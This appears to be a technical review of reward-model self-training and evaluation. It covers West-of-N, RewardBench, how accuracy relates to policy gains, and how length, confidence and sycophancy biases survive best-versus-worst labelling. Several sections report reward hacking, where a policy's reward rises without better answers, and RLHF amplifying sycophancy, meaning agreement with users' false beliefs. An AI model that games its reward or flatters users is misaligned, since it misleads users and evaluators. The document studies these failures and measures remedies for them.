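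Shi and colleagues think that self-labelled pairs preserve what the reward model has already learned, while policy-order pairs train it on improvements that are new to it. The results fit this account, including the reward model's slight loss of accuracy when trained on policy-order pairs alone. They also show that a developer relying only on RewardBench would have chosen the less useful labels.

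### The newer policy inherits the reward model's taste

Labels that assume the newer of two policies gives better responses are only partly independent of the reward model. The reward model ranked the responses used to train the newer policy, selected the checkpoint it scored highest, and filtered the pairs. The labels therefore largely reflect the newer policy's higher reward-model scores.

Suppose the reward model overrates confident answers. The policy learns to sound more confident, the reward model scores the new checkpoint highly, and the new pairs label the more confident response as better. Retraining on those pairs gives the reward model more examples of its existing bias. Length control reduces this problem for answer length but doesn't eliminate it. The policy's answers on AlpacaEval 2 still grew from 1,943 to 2,177 characters between the first and second updates.

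If Mutual-Taught had been applied to version 12 of Meta's social chat model, which the reward model overrated, it would have labelled that version's responses as better and reinforced the reward model's error. A modest number of human comparisons between the old and new policies would catch this, because they would test the assumption behind every label, that the new policy is better.

Shi and colleagues give a proof that each round brings an improvement, but it assumes that the pseudo-labels are unbiased. They also measure improvement by the reward model's own average score. Adding the same positive number to every score would raise that average without changing the reward model's rankings.

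### Anchors in newer loops

Several later systems retrain both the policy and the scorer but tie the training to something that neither controls. *SPARK* (2025) trains one model both to solve problems and to judge solutions, using tasks whose answers a program can check. In the coding experiments of *RLAnything* (2026), the policy's reward is the share of unit tests (small programs that check other programs) that its code passes, while the reward model learns to write better tests. When *RLAnything* trained agents to operate a computer, a policy that learned only from the improved reward model's step-by-step scores did better than one that learned from human-written scripts for checking the outcome.

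*Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) trains one 8-billion-parameter model alternately to write responses and to write the criteria for grading them. A separate, smaller judge applies the criteria. The judge stays fixed throughout training, so the model can change the criteria but not how the judge applies them.

*CoVerRL* (2026) uses no such anchor. The model answers each problem several times and takes the most common answer as the label. It then acts as a verifier and tries to reject labels that come from a mistake it makes repeatedly. But the verifier learns from the same voted labels, so a mistake that wins the vote and gets past the verifier becomes training data for both answering and verifying.

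## Does a higher accuracy score mean a better reward model?

A reward model can be accurate on held-out human comparisons, which mostly cover other models' responses, and still misjudge the policy's own.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measured how far the two kinds of accuracy can differ. They used Pythia-2.8B as the policy and an existing reward model, ArmoRM, in place of human preferences. They trained five reward models and varied the share of training pairs that came from the policy. ArmoRM labelled every pair, so the training sets differed only in their responses.

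| On-policy share of training pairs | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on other models' responses | Variance of the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 66.0 | 63.0 | 0.630 |
| 75% | 65.6 | 73.2 | 0.616 |
| 50% | 64.0 | 75.8 | 0.555 |
| 25% | 61.6 | 75.4 | 0.438 |
| 0% | 58.7 | 76.2 | 0.314 |

The reward model in the last row scores highest on a conventional test set but is the worst at ranking the policy's responses. Razin and colleagues found that reward models like this one trained policies poorly and tended to cause reward hacking, where the policy's score rises but its responses don't improve. A half-and-half mix, the proportion West-of-N uses, gained 5.3 points on the policy's responses and lost only 0.4 on the others. That supports training with on-policy responses, but these labels contained no errors, so the result doesn't show whether a teacher can label such responses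 well enough.

### An evaluator with the same taste

Best-of-N and post-training win rates test the reward model on the policy's responses, but the results depend on the judge. Pace and colleagues chose not to use the reward model they were training as the evaluator, because that risks reward hacking. They also avoided using GPT-4 to label the RLAIF pairs, because it was one of their two evaluators.

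The other evaluator, the Autorater, matched the human choice on 71.3% of summary comparisons it had not seen. If its errors were spread randomly over all pairs, even a system whose responses were always better could not have a win rate above 71.3%. Yet West-of-N's picks had a win rate of about 90%, so the Autorater must be far more consistent on those pairs. Two harmless facts could explain this. The best of 64 summaries is usually clearly better than an ordinary one, and some of the 28.7% reflects disagreement among annotators. But the Autorater and the reward model are also both T5 models trained on the same annotators' choices, so they may have learned the same shortcuts.

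Averaging over a thousand prompts removes most of the random error, but not a systematic error that both models share, which counts as an improvement. If the annotators slightly preferred summaries that sounded certain, and both models learned an exaggerated version of that preference, retraining that strengthened it further would raise the win rate. Accuracy on held-out human pairs might not fall, because those labels would also favour certainty. People who checked the summaries against the original posts could notice the problem, but neither the win rate nor the accuracy score would reveal it.

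GPT-4 did not learn from the same labels, so it should catch shortcuts specific to them. It is less likely to catch a bias towards length, and the prompt may have encouraged one. For the helpfulness comparisons, Pace and colleagues showed GPT-4 three worked examples, and the longer response was the preferred one in all three.

Using several evaluators reduces the effect of any one evaluator's biases. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found that reward models rank responses from their own base model, or from its close relatives, somewhat higher than other reward models do. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) used judges from four developers to compare its trained policies, and checked that the better policy wasn't simply writing longer responses. A bias shared by all four judges would still go unnoticed unless someone checked for it, as that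 team did for length.

### What a RewardBench score measures

*RewardBench* (2024) made it easy to compare reward models on a common set of 2,985 items, each with a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. According to *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), many pairs came from MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, with hand-checked labels. Others came from LLMBar or paired correct code with buggy code. The safety pairs test whether a reward model prefers a refusal when one is appropriate and an answer when it isn't.

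A score therefore measures how often a reward model agrees with these particular labels, and people don't always agree with them. In *RMB*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025) asked three annotators to compare a sample of RewardBench pairs. The annotators agreed with the labels on 74.8% of the helpfulness pairs and 89.1% of the harmlessness pairs. Surely the annotators were wrong in some of the disagreements, since bugs in code are easy to miss. But a reward model that scores 95% agrees with RewardBench more often than these annotators did, and the last few points may not bring it any closer to what people prefer.

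*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared 31 open reward models and found that gains on RewardBench, from about 80% to over 90%, did not consistently lead to higher scores on newer tests. Of the top 20 models, 16 shared a base model or had very similar training data. The table gives some of the paper's results, in per cent. The human-preference column uses votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers.

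| Scorer | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | Human preference | Average of seven benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2 20B | 90.2 | 56.3 | 61.0 | 67.1 |
| ArmoRM 8B | 90.4 | 66.5 | 60.6 | 67.4 |
| LDL-Reward-Gemma-2 27B | 95.0 | 72.5 | 62.4 | 71.0 |
| INF-ORM 70B | 95.1 | 76.5 | 64.2 | 73.8 |
| GPT-4o as a judge | 86.7 | 64.9 | 67.7 | 70.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 1B | 89.9 | 64.3 | 66.6 | 72.3 |
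| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B (Qwen3) | 93.7 | 78.2 | 70.6 | 79.3 |

GPT-4o scores 8 points lower than LDL-Reward on RewardBench but 5 points higher on human preferences. A model with one billion parameters now scores about 88% on RewardBench, as the 70-billion-parameter self-taught judge did in 2024, but only 64.3% on RewardBench 2.

Part of the drop between the two benchmarks comes from the format. On RewardBench 2, the scorer has to pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing scores 25% instead of 50%. A reward model that ranked the correct response above each of the other three 90% of the time, independently, would get 73% of prompts right. The three comparisons share the same correct response, so the real figure should be somewhat higher. InternLM2's 56.3% is far below that, so the content is also harder for it.

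Malik and colleagues took about 70% of their 1,865 prompts from unreleased conversations between people and chatbots, whereas RewardBench reused prompts from existing tests. The benchmark has six parts, and most use labels by construction or automatic checks:

- **Focus:** the wrong responses answer slightly altered versions of the prompt, much like the training pairs in Self-Taught Evaluators.
- **Precise instructions:** a program checks constraints such as "Answer without the letter u".
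- **Factuality:** two language models must agree on which responses contain errors. Some of the errors are deliberate.
- **Mathematics:** a majority vote supplies the answers, and people verify every item.
- **Safety:** the right response refuses or complies according to detailed rules, and people check the items.
- **Ties:** a question such as "Name a color of the rainbow" has several right answers. The reward model should score all of them above the wrong ones without strongly favouring any.

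The best reward model in the original paper, the Llama-based 8B version of Skywork-Reward-V2, scored 84.1% overall, with 98.4% on focus but only 66.3% on precise instructions. Reward models also detected deliberate factual errors more easily than errors that a model had made naturally. A scorer trained on constructed pairs could therefore score higher on a constructed test than on the policy's ordinary mistakes.

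Scores have changed little since then. *Skill-RM* (2026), published a year later, lists the same Skywork model at 84.1% and Auto-Rubric, a 32-billion-parameter judge that uses written criteria, at 82.3%.

### Does accuracy predict the trained policy?

A higher accuracy score broadly does mean a better reward model for best-of-N. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose among 16 responses to prompts from seven standard tests. The average accuracy of the models' picks had a correlation of 0.87 with their RewardBench 2 scores. The researchers deliberately used a fairly weak policy, because stronger ones got too many of the 16 responses right for the choice to matter. A high correlation across a wide range of reward models is also weak evidence about differences of one or two points, which is the size of West-of-N's accuracy gains.

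Reinforcement learning gave a different result. The team trained the same policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, against each of 17 reward models and averaged its scores on nine tests. The average was 54.1 before this training. The table shows seven of the runs. Its last two columns use different sets of tests, so they can't be compared with each other.

| Reward model's base and data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | Policy after training |
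|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B Instruct, Tulu and Skywork data | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Tulu 8B RL, Tulu and Skywork data | 68.7 | 52.4 | 59.8 |
| Tulu 8B SFT, Tulu and Skywork data | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu 8B SFT, Skywork data | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Tulu 8B SFT, Tulu data | 55.6 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| Tulu 8B SFT, Tulu data, three epochs | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu 8B SFT, reversed labels | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

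The most accurate reward model picked the best responses, but training with it barely improved the policy. Among reward models that shared the policy's lineage and training prompts, accuracy made a difference below 50% but almost none between 50% and 69%. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to copy the recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of downloading the model.

West-of-N meets both of their conditions, because its policy and reward model have the same base and use prompts from the same dataset. But Pace and colleagues treat best-of-64 results as a proxy for reinforcement learning, and those results are the only evidence of improvement in the second round. The first row of the table shows that this proxy can fail badly.

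One reason for the gap is that accuracy ignores how far apart the scores are. If a reward model gives nearly the same score to everything the policy writes, reinforcement learning has little to work with, however good the ranking. Let $V$ be the variance of the scores across the policy's responses to a prompt, averaged over prompts. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

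$$V^{-1/3}.$$

Cutting the variance to an eighth doubles this minimum. In experiments, a perfectly accurate reward model with artificially compressed scores improved the policy more slowly than less accurate ones. After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses.

However, the negative correlation depends heavily on that artificial model, which was one of only six. The other five, shown in the first table, rank in the same order by variance as by on-policy accuracy, so either measure would have ranked them equally well. Accuracy also matters more in long runs, where an inaccurate reward model eventually makes the policy worse. In the same table, using on-policy pairs doubled the variance, so West-of-N might speed up reinforcement learning even if accuracy stayed the same.

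The same group later trained four policies against a larger set of 13 reward models and found that accuracy was a poor predictor of how much the policies improved (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026, *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*). They argue that some ranking errors are harmless, since reinforcement learning generally makes a response more likely only if it scores above the policy's current average. Their "harm-aware" accuracy does not penalise an error when the wrongly favoured response scores below that average. This measure usually predicted the results better, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

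Both studies used ArmoRM as the ground truth, but ArmoRM agrees with only 60.6% of the human preferences in the Skywork comparison. Using it is acceptable for studying how a proxy differs from a known target, and Shang and colleagues saw similar trends with a GPT judge. But it leaves open how closely the results would match human judgments.

A judge's accuracy doesn't reliably predict the quality of the policy trained with it, either. In *R-Align* (2026), two judges had similar scores on three benchmarks, but the policy trained with one kept improving while the policy trained with the other collapsed, even though rewards rose steadily in both runs. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compared judges that reason in writing with judges that give only a verdict when choosing between short stories. The reasoning judges were more accurate at every size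 from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, yet the verdict-only judges produced higher-rated policies in seven of eight settings. In another experiment, a reasoning judge with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later version with 82.3%.

The ratings came from a larger judge from the same model family, which also gave only verdicts and had supplied the training labels for all the others. When Raychev and colleagues asked a different judge to compare 80 pairs of stories, it chose the verdict-only policy's story 42 times, about what chance would give. In one setting, 94% of that policy's stories opened with the same line. A human reader would notice this after a few stories, but the main evaluator still rated the policy highly.

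### A test for self-training claims

A convincing test needs fresh human comparisons of the current policy's responses. A developer can keep the cost down by running the old and new reward models on the same pairs and asking people to label only the pairs on which the models disagree. When the models agree, they are both right or both wrong, so the label can't change the difference in accuracy.

Suppose retraining raises accuracy by 1.6 points, as West-of-N did on summaries, and the old and new models disagree on 10% of pairs. With $n$ pairs, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is about $\sqrt{0.1/n}$, so $n$ must be about 1,560 for the gain to be two standard errors. People would need to label only the roughly 156 pairs on which the models disagree, and the new model would have to be right on about 58% of them.

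These labels show whether retraining helped, but they can't reveal a bias that both models share, because the two would agree. The test therefore also needs pairs in which a known bias of the teacher favors the worse response. RM-Bench has such pairs for style. The more elaborate response is the better one in its easy pairs and the worse one in its hard pairs. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) lists LDL-Reward, which scored 95.0% on RewardBench, at 92.4% on the easy pairs and 45.5% on the hard ones. The Llama-based 8B Skywork model fell only from 97.0% to 86.5%.

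If the teacher may favour length, the developer can pick pairs of the policy's responses that differ greatly in length, collect human labels for all of them, and report accuracy separately for pairs where people chose the longer response and pairs where they chose the shorter one. If retraining raises accuracy on the pairs where people chose the longer response and lowers it on the others, the reward model has mostly learned to favour length more strongly, even if its overall accuracy went up.

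## Does retraining on its own choices fix the scorer's preferences in place?

Retraining on best-versus-worst pairs can preserve a scorer's bias even when almost every label is right. If the teacher overrates long answers on every prompt, the student learns to do the same from its pairs. Errors that vary from prompt to prompt do less harm because they give the student no consistent pattern to learn.

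### How correct labels carry a bias

Suppose a teacher scores each response as

$$s = q + \ell,$$

where $q$ is the response's quality and $\ell$ its length. People care only about quality. Among the policy's responses to a prompt, the two vary independently, each with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 1. This is the earlier example with normal errors, except that the error is now always length.

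Quality and length contribute equally to the score. If two responses have scores that differ by $g$, then on average

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta q \mid g] = \mathbb{E}[\Delta \ell \mid g] = \frac{g}{2}.$$

This formula does not depend on N. With four samples, the best response is on average 1.5 standard deviations better and 1.5 standard deviations longer than the worst. With 64 samples, both differences are 3.3 standard deviations. The larger pool raises the share of correct labels from 89% to 99.9%, but length still makes up half the gap.

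A student that can detect both features then learns a score $aq + b\ell$ from these pairs. The teacher treats quality and length alike, so swapping them would not change the distribution of the data, and the student learns equal weights for both. Raising both weights together always lowers the Bradley–Terry loss, because every label agrees with the teacher's ranking. Longer training therefore makes the student more confident but no more accurate. On random pairs it picks the better response 75% of the time, the same as its teacher.

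Now suppose the teacher's errors are just as large but follow no pattern, so it overrates a different kind of response on each prompt. Half the gap is still error, and 99.9% of the labels are still correct. But quality is now the only feature that is consistently higher in the preferred response. With enough prompts, the student learns to rank by quality alone and could get every random pair right, although its teacher gets a quarter of them wrong. A real network would get some pairs wrong because it memorises some of the teacher's errors.

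A check of label accuracy can't distinguish random errors from systematic ones. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) draws the same distinction for human labels. Neural networks can often tolerate a lot of random label noise, but systematic noise pushes them in one direction, and standard training doesn't remove it.

### What human comparisons in the mix can correct

West-of-N trains the student on equal numbers of human comparisons and self-labelled pairs. In the two-feature example, suppose people compare random pairs of responses and choose by quality alone, following the Bradley–Terry model with a weight of 1. The table gives the approximate weights that minimise the loss on this mix with unlimited data.

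| Scorer | Weight on quality | Weight on length | Accuracy on random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 1.0 | 1.0 | 75% |
| Student, N = 2, unbiased human pairs | 1.3 | 0.7 | 85% |
| Student, N = 64, unbiased human pairs | 1.2 | 0.2 | 95% |
| Student, N = 64, human pairs with the teacher's bias | 1.0 | 1.0 | 75% |

Unbiased human pairs remove most of the length bias, especially when N is large. A larger N leaves the length bias in the self-labelled pairs, but it makes them so easy for the scorer to rank that they barely change its weights, so the human comparisons dominate. In this idealised setting the self-labelled pairs only do harm, since unlimited human pairs alone would give weights of 1 and 0. Developers add self-labelled pairs because real human comparisons are scarce and mostly off-policy.

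The last row is probably closer to practice, because Pace and colleagues mixed in the same human comparisons that had trained the teacher. If the teacher learned to favour length from those comparisons, the student will learn to favour it from them too. The human comparisons can correct a preference that the teacher acquired elsewhere, such as in pretraining or an earlier round of self-training, but a developer needs different labels to correct a bias in the original ones.

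### Do real reward models have such preferences?

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) found that five features (length, structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness) sway reward models more than people on average, though this isn't true of every feature. They had a language model rewrite responses to add more of one feature while keeping the rest as similar as possible. Three people judged each pair, with 100 pairs per feature. On average, the features had a correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with those of a strong reward model. The four reward models tested disagreed with the majority of the human judges on about 40% of pairs, and on more than half of the pairs that tested jargon or vagueness.

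The training data contained only mild versions of some of these preferences. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons, when only one response used jargon, annotators chose it 54.4% of the time. A reward model can apparently turn a slight preference in the data into a strong one, and it may not need much data to do so. In *From Lists to Emojis* (2024), a reward model developed a significant bias towards certain formats when biased examples made up less than 1% of its training data.

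Developers have tried to remove the best-known biases, with mixed results. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, four of them recent and highly ranked, on mathematics problems with three answers each: a short correct one, an incorrect one of similar length, and a correct one padded to more than twice the length. The oldest model favoured the padded answers. Several of the newer ones had the opposite bias and often preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one.

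All five also favoured confident answers. When the correct answer began with an expression of doubt, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. A user's wrong suggestion also led the reward models to prefer the wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time on questions they otherwise got right.

A scorer might also favour text that resembles its own base model's writing, as Malik and colleagues found for reward models. Fein and colleagues looked for a broader form of this preference by measuring how typical each response was of each of ten language models, relative to the others, and comparing that with its reward. The correlations were weak, averaging about 0.1, but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some models. Some styles raised the reward and others lowered it.

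Both of these studies tested reward models, so they offer only indirect evidence about self-preference in judges. Best-versus-worst selection should also limit self-preference, because both responses in a pair come from the same policy and any bonus the scorer gives to everything that policy writes cancels out. The bonus does not cancel when a pair compares responses from two different models. Even within a same-policy pair, the scorer can still prefer the policy's most typical responses.

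### When selection favours a feature

A scorer's bias affects its training pairs only if it changes which responses come out at the extremes. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived the condition for the best response. Sycophancy here means agreeing with a user's false belief. Let $g$ be 1 if a response agrees with the user's mistake and 0 if it corrects it, and let $U$ be the share of the policy's responses that score no higher. Best-of-N then changes the rate of agreement by

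$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{best of }N}[g] - \mathbb{E}[g] = N\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(g,\,U^{N-1}\big).$$

With N = 64, $U^{63}$ is 0.53 for a response at the 99th percentile and 0.001 for one at the 90th. The highest-scoring few per cent of responses therefore determine the result. A reward model could score corrections higher on average and still increase sycophancy if a few agreeing responses received the highest scores.

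The same argument covers the worst response if $1-U$ replaces $U$. If no scores tie, the average difference in agreement between the two responses in a training pair is

$$N\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(g,\,U^{N-1}-(1-U)^{N-1}\big).$$

The student therefore learns from the pairs to favour agreement when agreeing responses are more common at the very top of the ranking than at the very bottom.

Shapira and colleagues tested the first formula's prediction by adding a user's mistaken belief to factual questions. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses averaged a higher score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. As N grew, best-of-N selection made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the others.

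The experiment kept the reward model fixed and measured only the selected responses. If a developer retrained a reward model on such pairs, it would learn from most prompts to prefer corrections. That might reduce its sycophancy, because these prompts could outweigh the minority where agreement won. But if agreement won mainly on one recognisable kind of question, such as medical advice, the retrained model could learn to favour agreement there.

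### Does repetition make a bias worse?

In the two-feature example, repeated self-labelling doesn't increase length's share of the score. Without human pairs, each student copies its teacher's equal weights and becomes more confident. Adding unbiased human pairs reduces the length bias. If the student in the table with a length weight of 0.2 became the next teacher, its best and worst of 64 responses would differ in length by 0.8 standard deviations instead of 3.3.

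The policy can still get steadily worse even if the reward model never changes. A reward model with a constant preference for length rewards longer responses in every round, so the policy's responses can keep growing. A more confident reward model adds to the problem, because wider score gaps have the same effect in reinforcement learning as a weaker KL penalty. The fact that responses grew longer in Yuan and colleagues' experiments therefore doesn't show that their model's judging became more biased.

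*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* is the broadest test of repeated training, but it tests policies rather than scorers. Researchers at the University of Chicago gave language models one of seven traits, such as superstitious optimism or cynicism about people, then trained each new generation on the previous one's output. GPT-4o-mini rated the strength of the trait from 1 to 100, but no scorer selected the training examples.

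With ordinary fine-tuning on the model's answers, the traits mostly held steady or faded. With fine-tuning on free-form documents, a trait grew by 15 points or more in only 12 of 270 runs. With DPO, where the latest model's response was always labelled as better than the initial model's, traits grew reliably when each round continued from the previous model's weights. When each round restarted from the initial model, traits rarely grew. They did so only with a constant learning rate and a large dataset, and they stopped growing after the second round.

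The result suggests retraining each student from the same starting point, as West-of-N does, so that only the labels carry over between rounds. But a reward model might behave differently from a policy, and a scorer that picks the best and worst responses could apply stronger selection pressure than this experiment did.

Evidence about scorers themselves is thinner:

- In the experiments of He and colleagues, a growing share of pairs passed the confidence threshold in each round. Rising confidence is what the two-feature example predicts, but a scorer that was really improving would show it too.
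- A stronger length bias could explain why PairRM did worse on difficult chat questions after self-training, but He and colleagues did not measure that bias directly.
- The researchers behind *ConsistRM* found that a judge gained little from training on the majority of its current verdicts, and they blamed growing bias in those labels late in training.

Two studies measured position bias, a judge's tendency to favour a response because of where it appears. In one of them, Meta-Rewarding Language Models, a model trained on best-versus-worst pairs of responses and of its own judgments, and position bias rose sharply when it acted as meta-judge.

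*ConsistRM*, which labels existing pairs and stores its past labels, reduced position bias. On RewardBench, the ordinary accuracy of its 4B judge rose from 78.6% to 80.3%. Accuracy rose more, from 69.7% to 74.2%, when a verdict counted as correct only if the judge gave it in both orders. The gap between the two scores, which reflects sensitivity to order, shrank from 8.9 points to 6.1. Training on human labels left the gap almost unchanged, at 8.6 points.

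No published study appears to have measured a reward model's preference for length, confidence or agreement before and after training on best-versus-worst pairs. Pace and colleagues reported accuracy and win rates, which can both improve while such a preference grows.

### A policy that labels its own extremes

The closest measurement comes from *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which used a policy to score its own responses. As in CREAM, the responses were ranked by "implicit reward", which is how much more likely DPO had made each one. The policy wrote 16 responses to each prompt and trained on the best and worst.

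The preferred responses averaged 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones, although the policy had learned its preferences from UltraFeedback, where the preferred responses were hardly longer. The implicit reward may be unusually sensitive to length because it adds up a term for every token. Still, the result shows that best-versus-worst pairs can have a large length bias when the original labels have almost none.

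Chen and colleagues tried two remedies. They replaced half of the new pairs with original UltraFeedback pairs, and subtracted a length penalty from the implicit reward before choosing the best and worst responses. They set the penalty so that preferred and rejected responses had about the same average length. The table shows the results for Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, after one round.

| Share of original pairs | Length penalty | Average length (characters) | Length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 win rate (%) |
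|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 2,570 | 13.3 |
| Half | None | 2,600 | 15.9 |
| None | Matched | 2,109 | 18.9 |
| Half | Matched | 1,848 | 19.0 |
| Half | Twice the matched value | 1,185 | 14.9 |

Adding original pairs improved the win rate but didn't shorten the responses. This is worse than expected from the two-feature calculation, perhaps because the policy had already trained on UltraFeedback and the new run lasted only 300 steps. The original labels also came from GPT-4, so the experiment doesn't test human comparisons. The matched penalty worked much better, but doubling it removed most of the gain.

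All of these figures describe the policy. Chen and colleagues did not test whether its implicit reward favoured length more strongly after the round than before.

### Changing the teacher

A different teacher helps only if it doesn't have the same bias. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) had several reward models each pick the best and worst of the same five responses to each prompt, then trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct by DPO on each model's pairs.

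| Teacher | Average length (characters) | AlpacaEval 2 win rate (%) | Length-adjusted win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 1,968 | 32.1 | 26.1 |
| GRM, 2B | 2,193 | 47.5 | 37.5 |
| FsfairX | 2,368 | 49.7 | 37.8 |
| INF, 70B | 2,201 | 49.6 | 40.6 |
| GRM with a length penalty | 1,571 | 40.2 | 44.5 |
| FsfairX with a length penalty | 1,881 | 46.9 | 44.0 |

All three unmodified teachers made the policy's responses longer, and the 70-billion-parameter model was no better at avoiding this than the 2-billion-parameter one. FsfairX, the reward model that Mutual-Taught retrains, had a clear length bias on RewardBench. It was right on 95.1% of pairs in which the better response was longer, but only 77.9% of those in which it was shorter. GRM showed almost no gap, at 89.9% and 89.3%, but the policy it trained still wrote longer responses, so similar accuracy on both kinds of benchmark pair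 doesn't guarantee training pairs that are neutral on length.

Penalising length before selection shortened the responses and lowered the ordinary win rates, by 7 points with GRM, but raised the length-adjusted rates by 6 or 7 points. The penalty probably removed some useful content along with the padding.

A developer can also correct the teacher's internal representations. Shinoda and colleagues found the neurons whose activity tracked length, bold text and other surface features, and held each one at its median value. Policies trained with the modified teachers had length-adjusted win rates 2 to 4 points higher than those trained with the unmodified teachers, but their responses were about as long.

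Fein and colleagues calculated the average difference between each reward model's activations on padded and concise answers, then removed that direction from the activations. When the reward models then ranked 64 responses to each prompt, the average strength of the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.10 to 0.04. Length-adjusted win rates improved for four of the five models. The same approach failed for sycophancy because it couldn't reduce agreement with users' wrong answers without also reducing agreement with their correct ones or causing other problems.

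### Pairs that contradict the bias

A student can unlearn a preference if some training pairs contradict it. Bharadwaj and colleagues made such pairs from human comparisons in which neither response had the unwanted feature. GPT-4o rewrote the rejected response to add the feature, for example by filling the response with jargon, and the preferred response stayed labeled as better. The biased scorer doesn't affect this label, which comes from the earlier human choice and the way the pair was made.

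After fine-tuning on these pairs, the reward models disagreed with people on 32.5% of test pairs, down from 39.4%. Their average RewardBench scores barely changed. Disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but by only 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy.

Bharadwaj and colleagues explain the two increases as overcorrection. The reward models had favoured structured responses about as often as people did and sycophantic ones less often. The pairs always put the feature in the rejected response, so training on them lowers the feature's weight even when it is already low enough. A developer should therefore compare the scorer with people on a feature before training against it. A more balanced set would also include pairs in which the better response has the feature.

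Labeling pairs by how they were made, rather than by a scorer's judgment, doesn't remove bias in general. The Chicago experiment used no scorer and always labeled the latest model's response as better, yet this strengthened the trait because the trait distinguished the two responses. Mutual-Taught uses a similar rule, and its labels inherit the reward model's preferences through the policy. Labeling this way helps when the developer knows which difference the label should reward and keeps other differences between the responses small.

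### Correcting one bias can strengthen another

Suppose the teacher in the two-feature example also gave equal weight to confidence, which varies independently of quality and length. The best and worst of 64 responses would then differ by 2.7 standard deviations in each of the three features. If the developer removed length from the score, the differences in quality and confidence would both rise to 3.3. The training pairs would contain a stronger confidence bias even though the teacher's weight on confidence hadn't changed.

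Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, observed a similar shift in reinforcement learning. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against the Llama-based 8B version of Skywork-Reward-V2 and subtracted a penalty from the reward for each token. With the strongest penalty, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the policy's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Its multiple-choice accuracy didn't change. Without the penalty, confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed where they were before training, so the penalty caused the change.

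A likely reason is that a length penalty discourages hedging, which takes extra words, while the reward model already gives higher scores to confident answers. The experiment used one policy and one reward model and penalised length during policy training, so it doesn't show how often the same thing would happen when a developer penalises length while choosing training pairs.

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score from a fixed test set can reliably distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the bias elsewhere or removes too much. Their proof constructs four cases that differ only in the policy the developer starts from. The reward model, correction and test results are the same in all four, but the outcomes range from real improvement to harm. Knowing the true rewards on the test set perfectly would not help, because the optimised policies produce responses that the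 test set doesn't represent.

A review of 30 published corrections for biases in preference learning found that none reported enough evidence to show it had succeeded. The review recommends running best-of-N or a short round of reinforcement learning with at least two different starting policies, and measuring length, confidence and sycophancy along with correctness. For best-versus-worst pairs, a developer can start with the pools the method has already sampled and check how much the chosen and rejected responses differ in each of these features before any student trains on them.
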